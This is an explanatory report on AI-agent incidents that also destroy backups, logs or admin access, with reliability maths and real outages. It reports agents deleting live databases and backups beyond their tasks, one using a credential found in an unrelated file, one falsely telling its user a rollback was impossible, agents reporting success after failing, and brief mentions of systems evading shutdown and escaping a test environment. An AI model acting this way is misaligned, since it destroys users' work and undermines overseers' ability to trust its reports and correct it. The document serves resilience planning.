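# Failures that disable the means of recovery in AI deployments

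## What people need in order to repair an AI incident

A recovery-disabling failure is an incident that damages the means of repairing it. If an AI system deletes a company's customer records, the company can usually restore them from a backup. If the system also deletes the backup, or locks out the people who would restore the records, the harm lasts much longer and may be permanent. People need records, access, backups, tools and skilled staff to notice, stop, understand and repair an incident. These means of recovery deserve separate study because organisations now let AI systems run the computers that hold them.

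### Agents, credentials, logs and backups

Most of the AI systems in question are agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a command line, a browser or another company's service. An agent asked about a slow server can log in and change the server's settings, where a chatbot would write advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes systems that take on loosely specified goals, make long-term plans and run without continuous human intervention. Some start other agents to handle parts of a job.

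An agent needs permission for all this, and it shows that permission by presenting a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves who is asking and what they may do. The system checks the credential but cannot check whether the person or program using it has understood the task. The most powerful credentials give administrator access, which lets the holder change or delete anything in a system and lock everyone else out by removing their permissions.

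Computers keep logs of who logged in, which commands ran, which files changed, and when. In monitoring, software and people watch those logs and other signals for trouble. A backup is a copy of data that an organisation keeps in case it needs to replace the original. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes the information in logs as vital to detection, response and recovery. Backups are the only protective measure to which the guide gives its highest priority for incident response.

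### The six steps of a repair

Repair has six steps: noticing the fault, stopping it, finding out what happened, regaining access, restoring the lost data and services, and confirming that the system is sound. Nelson and colleagues cover most of the same work under the headings Detect, Respond and Recover. The steps overlap, and their order can change. For example, a team locked out of its systems may have to regain access before it can stop the fault.

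To notice a fault, an organisation needs a signal and somebody to receive it. Many organisations do not yet monitor for signs of AI faults, such as odd patterns in a model's output. Microsoft warns in its advice on AI incidents that they may first hear of trouble from customers or social media.

Stopping the fault requires a working control and an account with the authority to use it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the usual steps as revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, and freezing its queue of pending work. Microsoft tells responders to contain the fault first and investigate in parallel. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a vendor's guide, estimates that containment takes a competent team minutes, but this holds only if the team's own accounts still work.

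Finding out what happened requires records that the incident did not alter and people who can read them. When the incident involves an agent, investigators need a list of changed files, along with the instructions the agent received, the documents it retrieved, the tools it called and the version of the model that was running. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises organisations to log identifiers that link a user, a session and an action. Amazon Web Services (2026) stresses to its customers, many of whom lack such records, that nobody can create them afterwards. Microsoft points out that AI services often keep few logs, and keep them briefly, to protect users' privacy. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team that underestimates an incident may leave it running unmonitored on machines the team never examined.

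If an incident stops people's passwords from working, they need an account, key or physical route that it did not affect to regain access. Nelson and colleagues give rebuilding the system that checks everyone's logins as an example of a procedure to write down in advance.

To restore a system, people need an intact copy from before the damage, the tools to load it, and someone who knows which service must start first. The copy may contain the fault too, so the NIST guide calls for staff to check backups for corruption and signs of intrusion before using them. The agent may also need rebuilding, because the fault can persist in its stored memory and standing instructions.

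The last step, confirming that the system is sound, requires tests and an independent idea of what "sound" means. Unlike ordinary software, where a repaired defect stays repaired under the same input, an AI model can answer the same request differently tomorrow. One clean test therefore proves little, and Microsoft recommends monitoring for longer after each fix. *SoK* also suggests turning the incident into a permanent test that staff rerun after every later change.

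A loss at one step weakens the others. Without logs, for example, nobody can tell which backup predates the damage, so staff have to guess which one to restore, even if every copy is intact. Skilled staff matter at every step, and they are needed for longer than they once were. Nelson and colleagues write that organisations used to recover from most incidents within a day or two and now often take weeks or months.

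### What counts as a recovery-disabling failure

An incident belongs to this class if people had a means of recovery that would have worked, and the incident destroyed it, falsified it or made it inaccessible. Partial damage counts. The size of the original loss does not matter, so some alarming cases fall outside the class.

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted the whole autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude recovered the files because the storage service Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*).

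An earlier case came closer to disabling recovery. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recounts how an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a user, Jason Lemkin, during a freeze on changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered everything. Here too the means of recovery had survived, but a more trusting user would have believed the agent and lost the data, just as if the saved state had been deleted.

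Some actions affect the outside world in ways that no repair could reverse. These differ from failures that disable recovery, because no means of reversal ever existed for the agent to disable. Vanlightly gives the example of an email sent to the wrong person, which no log, backup or administrator can make unread once the recipient has read it.

The same reasoning applies to an organisation that never made a backup. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, erasing months of work. If an editing team in that position had no second copy, it was poorly prepared and needs to start making backups. The failure was recovery-disabling only if the team had a second copy and the deletion reached that too, in which case the team needs to keep its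 backups where the agent cannot reach them.

### An invented firm

Suppose a twelve-person firm sells booking software to dentists. It rents its servers from a hosting company, and an AI agent maintains them. The agent installs updates, answers alarms at night, writes the logs and runs the nightly backup. It has administrator access because it kept stopping to ask for permission when it had less. The engineer who used to do this work left in the spring.

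One night the disks fill up. The agent has a standing instruction to keep the servers healthy and delete anything the firm no longer needs. It mistakes the live customer database for a leftover and deletes it, along with the backups, which are the largest files in storage, and the logs, which are the most numerous. It also removes the staff's administrator accounts, since nobody has used them for months. Every request carries a valid credential. The table shows what the firm finds in the morning.

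| Step | What the firm relied on | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Alerts from the agent | Telephone calls from dentists; the agent's report records a successful clean-up |
| Stop it | Staff administrator accounts | The hosting company can switch off every server at once |
| Find out what happened | Logs on the same servers | The hosting company's list of requests, with times but no reasons |
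| Regain access | Staff administrator accounts | The owner can prove their identity to the hosting company, which takes two days |
| Restore the losses | Nightly backups | A three-week-old test copy on a developer's laptop |
| Confirm that the system is sound | The agent's own health checks | Nothing, until staff write tests themselves |

The firm can still notice the fault, but only late, and can stop it only by closing for the day. It regains access because someone outside the firm holds a key. It can investigate and restore only in small part, and it cannot confirm the repair. Everything in the right-hand column was beyond the reach of the agent's credentials, though none of it was there by design.

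Small changes would have led to different outcomes in the table. With a backup in an account where the agent could add data but not delete it, people could still have restored what was lost. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend similar protection for logs, with agents kept where they have no write access to them and human approval required before any log is deleted.

*AIR* (2026) proposes building detection, containment and recovery into the agent's working loop so that it can repair its own mistakes. For errors that its rules recognise, this may well be the fastest repair available, but *AIR* acknowledges that it depends on the quality of those rules and of the agent's reasoning. The booking firm's agent had recorded a success. Vanlightly describes a real agent in the same state, Google's Gemini command-line tool, which tried to create a folder, failed, and carried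 on as if it had succeeded. It moved a user's files one by one into the folder that did not exist, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in that folder. Vanlightly concludes, persuasively for failures of this kind, that the error which causes the damage can also spoil the agent's attempt to fix it, so recovery may have to depend on people and systems outside the agent.

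### Accident, attack and an AI system's own choice

The booking firm suffered an accident. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did harm with no attacker involved. The cases establish that such accidents happen but not how often, and Cyera is a security vendor that sells protection against them.

An attacker could have caused the same incident by stealing the agent's credential, or simply by asking the agent to do it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which a malicious insider tells a maintenance agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

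The remaining cause is the agent's own choice. An agent may do something harmful because it serves its goal, as when an agent told to maximise running time switches off security updates to avoid restarts. The six agencies also mention systems that misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. In one reported case, OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Such choices can be hard to distinguish from accidents. For example, whether the booking firm's agent made a mistake or "chose" to give up the backups to keep the disks healthy is partly a matter of wording.

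The cause hardly matters for the repair. The firm has no backups, whatever deleted them, and the table's right-hand column stays much the same under all three causes. The staff also do not know the cause on the first morning. Kovrr observes that standard response plans assume an adversary and that deciding what kind of incident it is takes longer than containing it. Official definitions can add to the delay. The definition that Nelson and colleagues take from US law requires harm "without lawful authority" or a breach of law or policy, and an agent acting on valid permissions does not fit it well. Their wider term, "adverse event", covers harmful events regardless of cause, and a firm would do better to start its repair by treating the failure as one.

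The cause does affect how far people can trust what is left. Accidents aren't deliberate, so a backup that looks intact after one probably is. An attacker, or a system working against its operators, may have tampered with the backup and may still be active during the repair. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore advises defenders to assume that destructive code will target the recovery mechanism, and to keep at least one copy offline or under separate administration. Such a copy would have protected the booking firm equally well from its accident, but a backup designed only for accidents offers much weaker protection against an attack.

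### What is old and what is new

Much of this would be familiar to anyone who has managed computer systems. A careless script with administrator access can delete a backup as thoroughly as an agent can. Attackers already target backups, and Cohesity, which sells backup systems, lists four ways they do it: corrupting the saved copies, switching off the backup jobs, encrypting the storage and stealing the copies. The six agencies insist that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and belong under the same security practices. Microsoft finds that the established rules of crisis management, such as putting one person clearly in command, apply unchanged to AI incidents.

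An AI agent can do damage faster than a person can step in, so people need a way to restore what was lost. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an incident in which the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted one developer's work at more than 450 files a second. A script can delete files as quickly, but somebody has to write it first and may read it over before running it, whereas an agent composes its commands as it goes.

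Agents also tend to hold broad permissions, because their work is varied and each denied request interrupts it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe organisations that grant wide access at the start and never review it. The founder of the software company PocketOS, lifeof_jer, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that one request from an agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. Broad permissions also make incidents harder to investigate, because when an agent misuses access that it legitimately holds, the log entries look like routine work.

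Agents also follow instructions more loosely than scripts, which do what their text specifies every time. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, observes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift, and that after a mistake it tends to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help. According to Cross, the developer who lost 48,000 files had told Claude Code to change only a test copy. Such an instruction makes harm less likely but doesn't limit how much harm the agent can do. The agent's permissions set that limit, and at the booking firm they covered the database, the backups, the logs and the accounts of everyone who might have stepped in.

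## Shared dependencies between a system and its repair

At the invented booking firm, one credential gave access to both the data and everything that could have restored it. Such incidents are rare compared with the ordinary ones that staff fix in an hour or two, so an organisation that only counts incidents will hardly notice them, even though they can cause more hours of lost service than all the others combined.

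### Why rare incidents can dominate downtime

Suppose an organisation has n incidents a year, and a share q of them disable recovery. A repair takes r hours when the means of recovery are intact and R hours when they are lost. The expected downtime in a year is then

n[(1 − q)r + qR]

A system might have four incidents a year, of which 5% disable recovery. If ordinary incidents take 2 hours each to repair and disabling ones take 200, the ordinary incidents contribute 4 × 0.95 × 2 = 7.6 hours of repair time a year. The disabling ones contribute 4 × 0.05 × 200 = 40 hours, for a total of 47.6 hours. If no incidents disabled recovery, the total would be 8 hours.

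| Change | Downtime a year | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | – |
| Halve r, the ordinary repair time | 43.8 | 3.8 |
| Halve q, the share that disables recovery | 27.8 | 19.8 |
| Halve R, the repair time without means of recovery | 27.6 | 20.0 |

Halving q saves about five times as much downtime as halving r. Halving the length of the worst repairs saves as much downtime as preventing half of them, which matters because some will happen anyway. With these repair times, disabling incidents cause more than half of all downtime once q exceeds r/(r + R), or about 1%, so the result does not depend on q being as high as 5%.

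An organisation can easily miss this in its own records. At four incidents a year and a q of 5%, a disabling incident occurs once every five years on average, and the chance of seeing none in three years is about 54%. After three years without one, the records show 8 hours of downtime a year, all from ordinary repairs, so managers who read them will spend their money on improving r.

The figures are illustrative, since collections of agent incidents such as Cyera's cannot provide a value for q. The formula also gives every hour of closure equal weight, although a small firm can survive a hundred two-hour closures more easily than one 200-hour closure. If the data are permanently lost, R has no finite value.

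### Common-cause failure

The size of q depends largely on whether a system and the means of repairing it can fail together. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables two things people expected to fail independently. Reliability engineers have studied such events since the 1970s, mostly in nuclear plants, because they undo the benefit of having a spare.

The simplest way to calculate their effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model divides the failures of a component into those that strike it alone and those that strike its partner too. Beta (β) is the shared fraction. If each of two copies is unavailable for a fraction p of the time, both are unavailable for roughly

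((1 − β)p)² + βp

Suppose that each copy is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are fully independent (β = 0), both copies are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of the failures are shared (β = 0.1), independent failures overlap 0.009², or 0.0081%, of the time, and shared failures take down both copies 0.1% of the time. Both copies are then down about 0.11% of the time, or nine and a half hours a year, almost all of it because of shared failures.

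Adding a third copy lowers the total only from 0.108% to 0.100%, because it nearly eliminates the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Halving β lowers the total to 0.06% without any improvement in the copies themselves.

Backups and spare accounts also sit idle, so they can fail without anybody noticing. Rausand and Lundteigen give the term for shared-cause failures as βλτ/2, where β is the fraction of failures with a shared cause, λ is the failure rate and τ is the time between tests. The term includes τ/2 because a hidden failure lasts, on average, half the time between tests. A backup that staff test every month is therefore out of action from shared causes for a twelfth as long as one they test every year.

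Rausand and Lundteigen also distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever the components share that exposes them both to that cause. A faulty update is a root cause, and running the same software is a coupling factor. Other coupling factors include the same staff, procedures, location and design. For an AI agent, the obvious one to add is a credential that opens both the system and its backup. Removing a coupling factor also protects against root causes nobody has thought of.

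### How far to trust a value of beta

The model assumes that a shared cause always disables every copy, which is too pessimistic for a group of five or six. American nuclear plants commonly use a related model with several parameters, the alpha-factor model (Degonish, 2026, *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*). Some definitions of common-cause failure also exclude cascades, in which one failure causes the next. An outage that cuts off the engineers who would repair it is a cascade, so the formula describes it only loosely. It would still be wrong to multiply the two probabilities as if they were independent.

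The larger difficulty is finding β. Engineers usually take it from expert judgement or a checklist. A checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 scores eight factors, gives shared procedures more weight than physical separation, and can produce values from 0.1% to 30%. Such estimates tend to be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and estimated β at 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and other safety equipment, where the industry's data handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The results varied widely between installations.

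AI agents have no comparable record, and experiments so far have given mixed results. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to a second. When the agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. The matching figure for the two copies in the example above, with a β of a tenth, would be about 6%. The comparison is loose, since these percentages also depend on how often each agent fails, and in a handoff the second agent may inherit the first one's mistake. But sharing a model clearly mattered, because the overlap shrank when the second agent used a different one. Using one from another vendor made no further difference.

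Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied a version of the beta-factor model to three agents, each built on a different model, that read chemical hazard statements from saved web pages and decided by majority vote. The vote was wrong in one of 90 runs, compared with about three expected if the agents failed independently. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the runs covered only nine substances. Tunctürk and colleagues had no measurement of the shared fraction, so they tried five values from 0 to 1 in their calculations. They also point out that the program that counts the votes is a shared component. If it failed on 5% of requests, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the second-best of the three models.

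Even a good measurement of β from this year's models may be too low for next year's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate, and when they share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

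For most organisations, a list of what the system and its repair have in common is more useful than a number for β. Rausand and Lundteigen call this approach explicit modelling, in which the analyst names each shared cause instead of covering them all with one percentage. Three large outages, none caused by AI, show what such a list has to contain.

### Three outages that cut off their own repair

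On 4 October 2021, Facebook accidentally disconnected all its data centres from one another and from the internet. Facebook (2021) reported the next day that engineers doing routine maintenance had run a command to check the capacity of the network between the data centres, and that the command had taken down every connection. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug. Facebook's address servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find its sites, were still running. But Facebook had set them to withdraw from the internet whenever they lost contact with the data centres, so they all became unreachable.

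The engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network. Facebook's out-of-band channel, a way to communicate or reach equipment without depending on the system being repaired, was also down, and Facebook's account gives no reason. Many of the tools for investigating outages depended on the address servers and had stopped working when those servers did. The company sent people to the buildings, where physical security and tamper-resistant hardware slowed them further. *Facebook outage analysis*, by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks from outside, puts the outage at more than seven hours. Everything else came back once the connections between data centres were restored.

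Early on 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, deleted a filter from the settings of some routers while upgrading the network. Routing data flooded the core of the network and crashed it within minutes. The outage lasted 26 hours. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call the emergency number.

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the regulator commissioned, explains why the repair took so long. The management network, which engineers use to reach and fix equipment, ran over the core that had failed. The operations centre had no backup link from another company. Most staff phones were on Rogers, so staff could not call one another. The company did not start sending out competitors' SIM cards for almost five hours. The error logs were on routers that nobody could reach. Rogers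 had also made several changes that night, so engineers could not tell which one to reverse, and at first they suspected the wrong equipment.

They needed about 14 hours to identify the cause, and the first customers had service again about two hours later. This resembles the gap between r and R in the formula, in that the repair was fairly quick but finding the fault took much longer.

Rogers had also underestimated the risk of the upgrade because the earlier phases had gone well. It first rated the upgrade as high risk, but after those phases its scoring method lowered the rating to low, which meant less review and no laboratory test.

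In October 2025, customer support at Amazon Web Services (AWS) failed during an outage of its services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a timing fault in the automation that maintains network addresses. The fault left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, without a working address in one region. The automation could not correct the error, so engineers had to fix it by hand. Some of their internal tools also depended on DynamoDB and had to be repaired first.

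AWS customers could not open, read or update support cases for almost three hours. The support centre had moved to another region as designed, but a system that looks up account details was returning incorrect data. The support centre could bypass a lookup that failed outright, but it used the incorrect data and blocked legitimate customers. Some customers also could not sign in to manage their servers.

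AWS restored the database in under three hours. The system that manages its physical servers then failed under the backlog, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Later that morning, automatic health checks made the outage worse by marking working equipment as faulty and removing it from service, until engineers turned off the automatic removal. New server launches did not fully return to normal until more than eleven hours after the database recovered.

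### Finding shared dependencies before launch

All three companies discovered some of these dependencies during a repair. *Recovery and Aftermath*, a chapter by Perry, O'Connor and other Google engineers, advises responders to list the infrastructure and tools they need early in a recovery and to ask whether an attacker has compromised any of them. For example, if an attacker controls the server that configures the staff's laptops, the team has to plan how to repair that server before it rebuilds any laptops. The list is more useful if the team makes it before an agent goes live, while there is still time to change the dependencies.

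An organisation can start by listing what each of the six repair steps needs, including accounts, tools, data, telephones and people. Next to each item, it then notes every identity, supplier or network that could by itself disable that item. The table does this for the booking firm. "Agent" means the agent's credential, and "host" means the hosting company and its network.

| Step | Before | Can disable it | After | Can disable it |
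|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Alerts from the agent | Agent, host | An outside service that makes a test booking every ten minutes | Outside service |
| Stop it | Staff accounts on the servers | Agent, host | An emergency account that the agent cannot change | Host |
| Find out what happened | Logs on the servers | Agent, host | A copy of the logs with a second supplier | Second supplier |
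| Regain access | Staff accounts on the servers | Agent, host | The same emergency account | Host |
| Restore the losses | Backups on the servers | Agent, host | A daily copy with the second supplier, which can also run it | Second supplier |
| Confirm that the system is sound | The agent's health checks | Agent, host | Tests that staff wrote and keep on two laptops | Neither supplier |

An emergency account is an administrator account that the firm keeps separate from its normal systems and uses only when ordinary access fails. Before the changes, either the agent or the host could disable every step, but the agent can no longer disable any of them.

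The firm can accept the marks that remain in the last column. If the second supplier fails, the firm loses its spare copies, but the booking service keeps running. If the host fails completely, there is nothing left to stop, and the firm can restart from the copy held elsewhere. The firm has to avoid an event that takes down both the service and a step needed to repair it.

The firm must also check what each item in the "After" column depends on. Suppose the owner registered with both suppliers under the same email address, and the firm's email runs on the servers that the agent maintains. Whoever controls those servers can read the messages that reset both passwords. The two suppliers look independent in the table, but both accounts depend on that email address, so the firm should move at least one registration to an address hosted elsewhere. If the firm adds a second agent to watch the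 first, it should also record which model each one uses, given what Bhardwaj and colleagues found.

A table like this records only what people believe about their systems. Facebook had an out-of-band channel and AWS had a second region for support, so both would probably have marked those rows as safe. Rogers had held drills before its outage, but Xona Partners found that the drills had missed its lack of backup links and spare phones. Facebook had long practised taking whole regions offline, which it says helped it restart without overloading its electrical systems, but it had never simulated losing the network between its data centres. The booking firm could test its table by blocking the agent's credential and the host's network for an hour on a quiet Sunday and having staff attempt each step with only what the "After" column lists.

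### The industrial rule of separation, and its price

Industrial plants have long kept protective systems separate from the controls they protect. On an oil platform, ordinary controls hold the pressure within its normal range, and an emergency shutdown system closes the valves if the pressure climbs too high. If both measured the pressure through the same pipe connection and dirt blocked it, the controls would let the pressure rise and the shutdown system would not detect it. Norwegian petroleum regulations therefore require that where a plant needs more than one safety barrier, "there shall be sufficient independence between barriers". Hauge and colleagues explain that operators must take measures in design or operation to prevent several barriers from failing at once.

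The rule requires only "sufficient" independence because complete independence is out of reach. Two barriers on the same platform are exposed to the same weather and usually maintained by the same crew. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to techniques for making AI models safe. Combining several techniques cuts the risk sharply only to the extent that they do not fail for the same reasons. When an agent maintains servers, the agent is the control system, and the protective systems are the backups, the logs and the ability to stop the agent. The rule implies that the agent's credential should not allow it to damage any of them.

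After its outage, Rogers decided to give its wireless and wireline services separate core networks. In its *Responses to new RFIs* (2022), it put the capital cost at 261 million Canadian dollars, excluding running costs. Xona Partners did not consider the shared core a design flaw, since many large operators have one, and described separation as a trade-off among cost, resilience and complexity. The new core is meant to stop all customers from losing service at once. Other measures would have sped up the repair: an independent management network, links from other companies to the operations centre, and backup phones for the response team. Rogers confirmed in July 2025 that it had implemented all of Xona's recommendations, according to the CRTC's *General Information*, the regulator's file on the outage.

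Separate systems also need separate upkeep. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid using different equipment for the same job because the added complexity leads to mistakes in maintenance. Each extra route into a system also gives an attacker another way in. At Facebook, the security that kept intruders out of its data centres also delayed its own engineers, but the company concluded that better daily protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

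The downtime formula gives a rough limit on how much is worth spending on separation. If an hour of downtime costs the booking firm 500 dollars and the earlier figures hold, halving q saves about 9,900 dollars a year. That would probably pay for a second storage account, an outside monitoring service and some Sundays of testing, but not for a duplicate of everything the firm runs.

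## Deleted data and deleted backups

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, an agent deleted its live database and every recent backup that the founder could find. The company had no recent copy of its data outside its hosting company.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day as lifeof_jer. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it found a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.

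The agent needed a credential for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request. Railway's system accepted the token and, without requiring confirmation, deleted the volume, which held the live data. This took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

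Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the past three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment company kept billing them.

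More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running again on the old copy, with large gaps, although *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) counts those hours as downtime. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

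### The founder's account and Railway's

Crane said the backups were lost because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. Railway warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, describes the storage differently. The agent's request went through an older route into Railway's systems, which deleted the volume at once and passed the deletion on to the backups. This made the backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in case it loses hardware or a whole data centre. Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back, but doesn't specify which copies Railway used to restore it.

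Crane's account is good evidence that PocketOS had no recent copy of its data within reach and no way to find out whether one existed. It cannot establish that the data was gone, because Crane could not see into Railway's storage and was writing before the recovery. Railway's account establishes that the data still existed, and although Railway has an obvious interest in saying so, Crane confirmed the recovery. The incident still left PocketOS unable to recover its data for about three days, because it could neither see the backup nor load it. Part of the delay came from a support engineer who, Railway told Chandler, had assumed somebody else was already handling the request.

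The two accounts also disagree about tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab writes that a token can cover a whole account, one team's workspace, or one project, and that a project token can be confined to a single environment such as staging. Users can also grant outside applications individual permissions. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice clear. Crane still has a point, because account, workspace and project tokens are limited in where they work but not in what they can do there. A project token for managing PocketOS's live domains could presumably have deleted the live volume too.

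### DataTalks.Club, Replit and a television series

Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, had lost a database and its backups in a similar way. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes using the agent Claude Code with Terraform, a program that builds servers and databases from a written description and records what it has built in a file. Grigorev had changed laptops and left that file on the old one, so Terraform treated the site as not yet built and began creating a second one. He stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates.

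While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old file across. The agent replaced the current file with the old one and had Terraform delete everything listed in it, which was now the real site. That removed the servers, the network, the database with two and a half years of students' work, and all the automatic backups. Fortune (2026) also traces the deletion to the set-up mistake on the new laptop.

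The AWS control panel showed that a backup had run at 2 a.m., but the backup itself was not listed. Grigorev upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and support staff then found a copy he could not see. AWS restored the data 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Without that copy, Grigorev expected to lose the records of older courses permanently.

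In the Replit case of July 2025, the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. Despite the agent's claim that a rollback would not work, Jason Lemkin could access the saved state all along. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either invented the claim or lacked information about what the platform could do. Both are plausible, and in either case it makes sense to ask the host, not the agent, what is recoverable. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback system.

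An AI agent probably did not cause the loss of the edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality series, in October 2026. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had wiped it, and *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) says hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown, and *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) treated the AI claim as disputed from the start. TV4 then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4 is an interested party, but its explanation is unflattering, and Aftonbladet's sources were anonymous. The raw footage survives. Editors must recut every episode, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire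 Season* (Prada, 2026).

| Case | What was deleted | What survived | Who held it | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Live database; access to recent backups | A three-month-old copy; current data at the host | Railway held the current data | About three days for the full data |
| DataTalks.Club | Database, automatic backups, servers and network | One copy invisible to the customer | AWS | 24 hours |
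| Replit | Live database | An earlier saved state | Replit | Not reported |
| Television edit (AI role denied) | Finished edit of one season | Raw footage | Not reported | Months; premiere delayed to 2027 |

### How one deletion reaches the copies

Nothing suggests that the agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were trying to delete backups. Permission to delete the data also covered the backups, because the host's systems treated a backup as part of what it protected. PocketOS's agent could therefore have deleted the backups without knowing they existed, whereas the fictional booking firm's agent had to find its backups and delete them as a separate step.

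Deleting backups along with a service makes sense when the deletion is intended. A customer who closes a service seldom wants to keep paying to store its backups, and privacy rules may require deleting them too. But when the deletion is unintended, extra backups of the same kind add no protection. DataTalks.Club had a backup from every night, and a longer series would have been deleted too.

The customers' own credentials did not give access to the surviving copies, so the agents could not reach them either. This protected the data but slowed the repair, because both customers had to wait for a supplier's support staff to act. Crane got attention by contacting Railway's chief executive on social media, and Grigorev by paying for a better plan.

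A backup's age matters as well as the time it takes to restore. PocketOS could get its three-month-old copy running within about a day or wait three days for current data. It had not planned for either option in advance. Railway kept its disaster copies to protect against its own hardware failures, so a customer who relies on one is using a backup that wasn't designed for customers' needs.

### Safeguards and how they fail

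Neither customer had a recent copy of its data that it controlled and that the deletion could not reach. Other safeguards make a deletion less likely or easier to reverse, but if they all fail, only such a copy limits how much work the customer can lose.

The copy should be in a different account, preferably with a different supplier, under credentials that the agent never holds. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, in separate storage that retains earlier versions of each file. PocketOS's agent used a token it had found in a file, and an agent could similarly get into a backup account if the password is on the laptop where it works. Keeping only the latest copy is also risky. If an agent corrupts records on Monday and nobody notices until Friday, the corrupted records will already have replaced the last good copy.

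An immutable backup is a copy that nobody, including administrators, can change or delete before a set date. It can withstand an agent with full administrator access, but only until the lock expires. If each copy is locked for 30 days and an agent switches off the job that makes new ones, the last good copy can be deleted a month later. The lock also preserves faulty data, and it can make it harder for an organisation to erase someone's records when the law requires it. It may not cover the catalogue, which is the index of what each backup holds. A specialist quoted by ITWeb on attacks in South Africa has seen intruders corrupt catalogues so that victims cannot restore their data.

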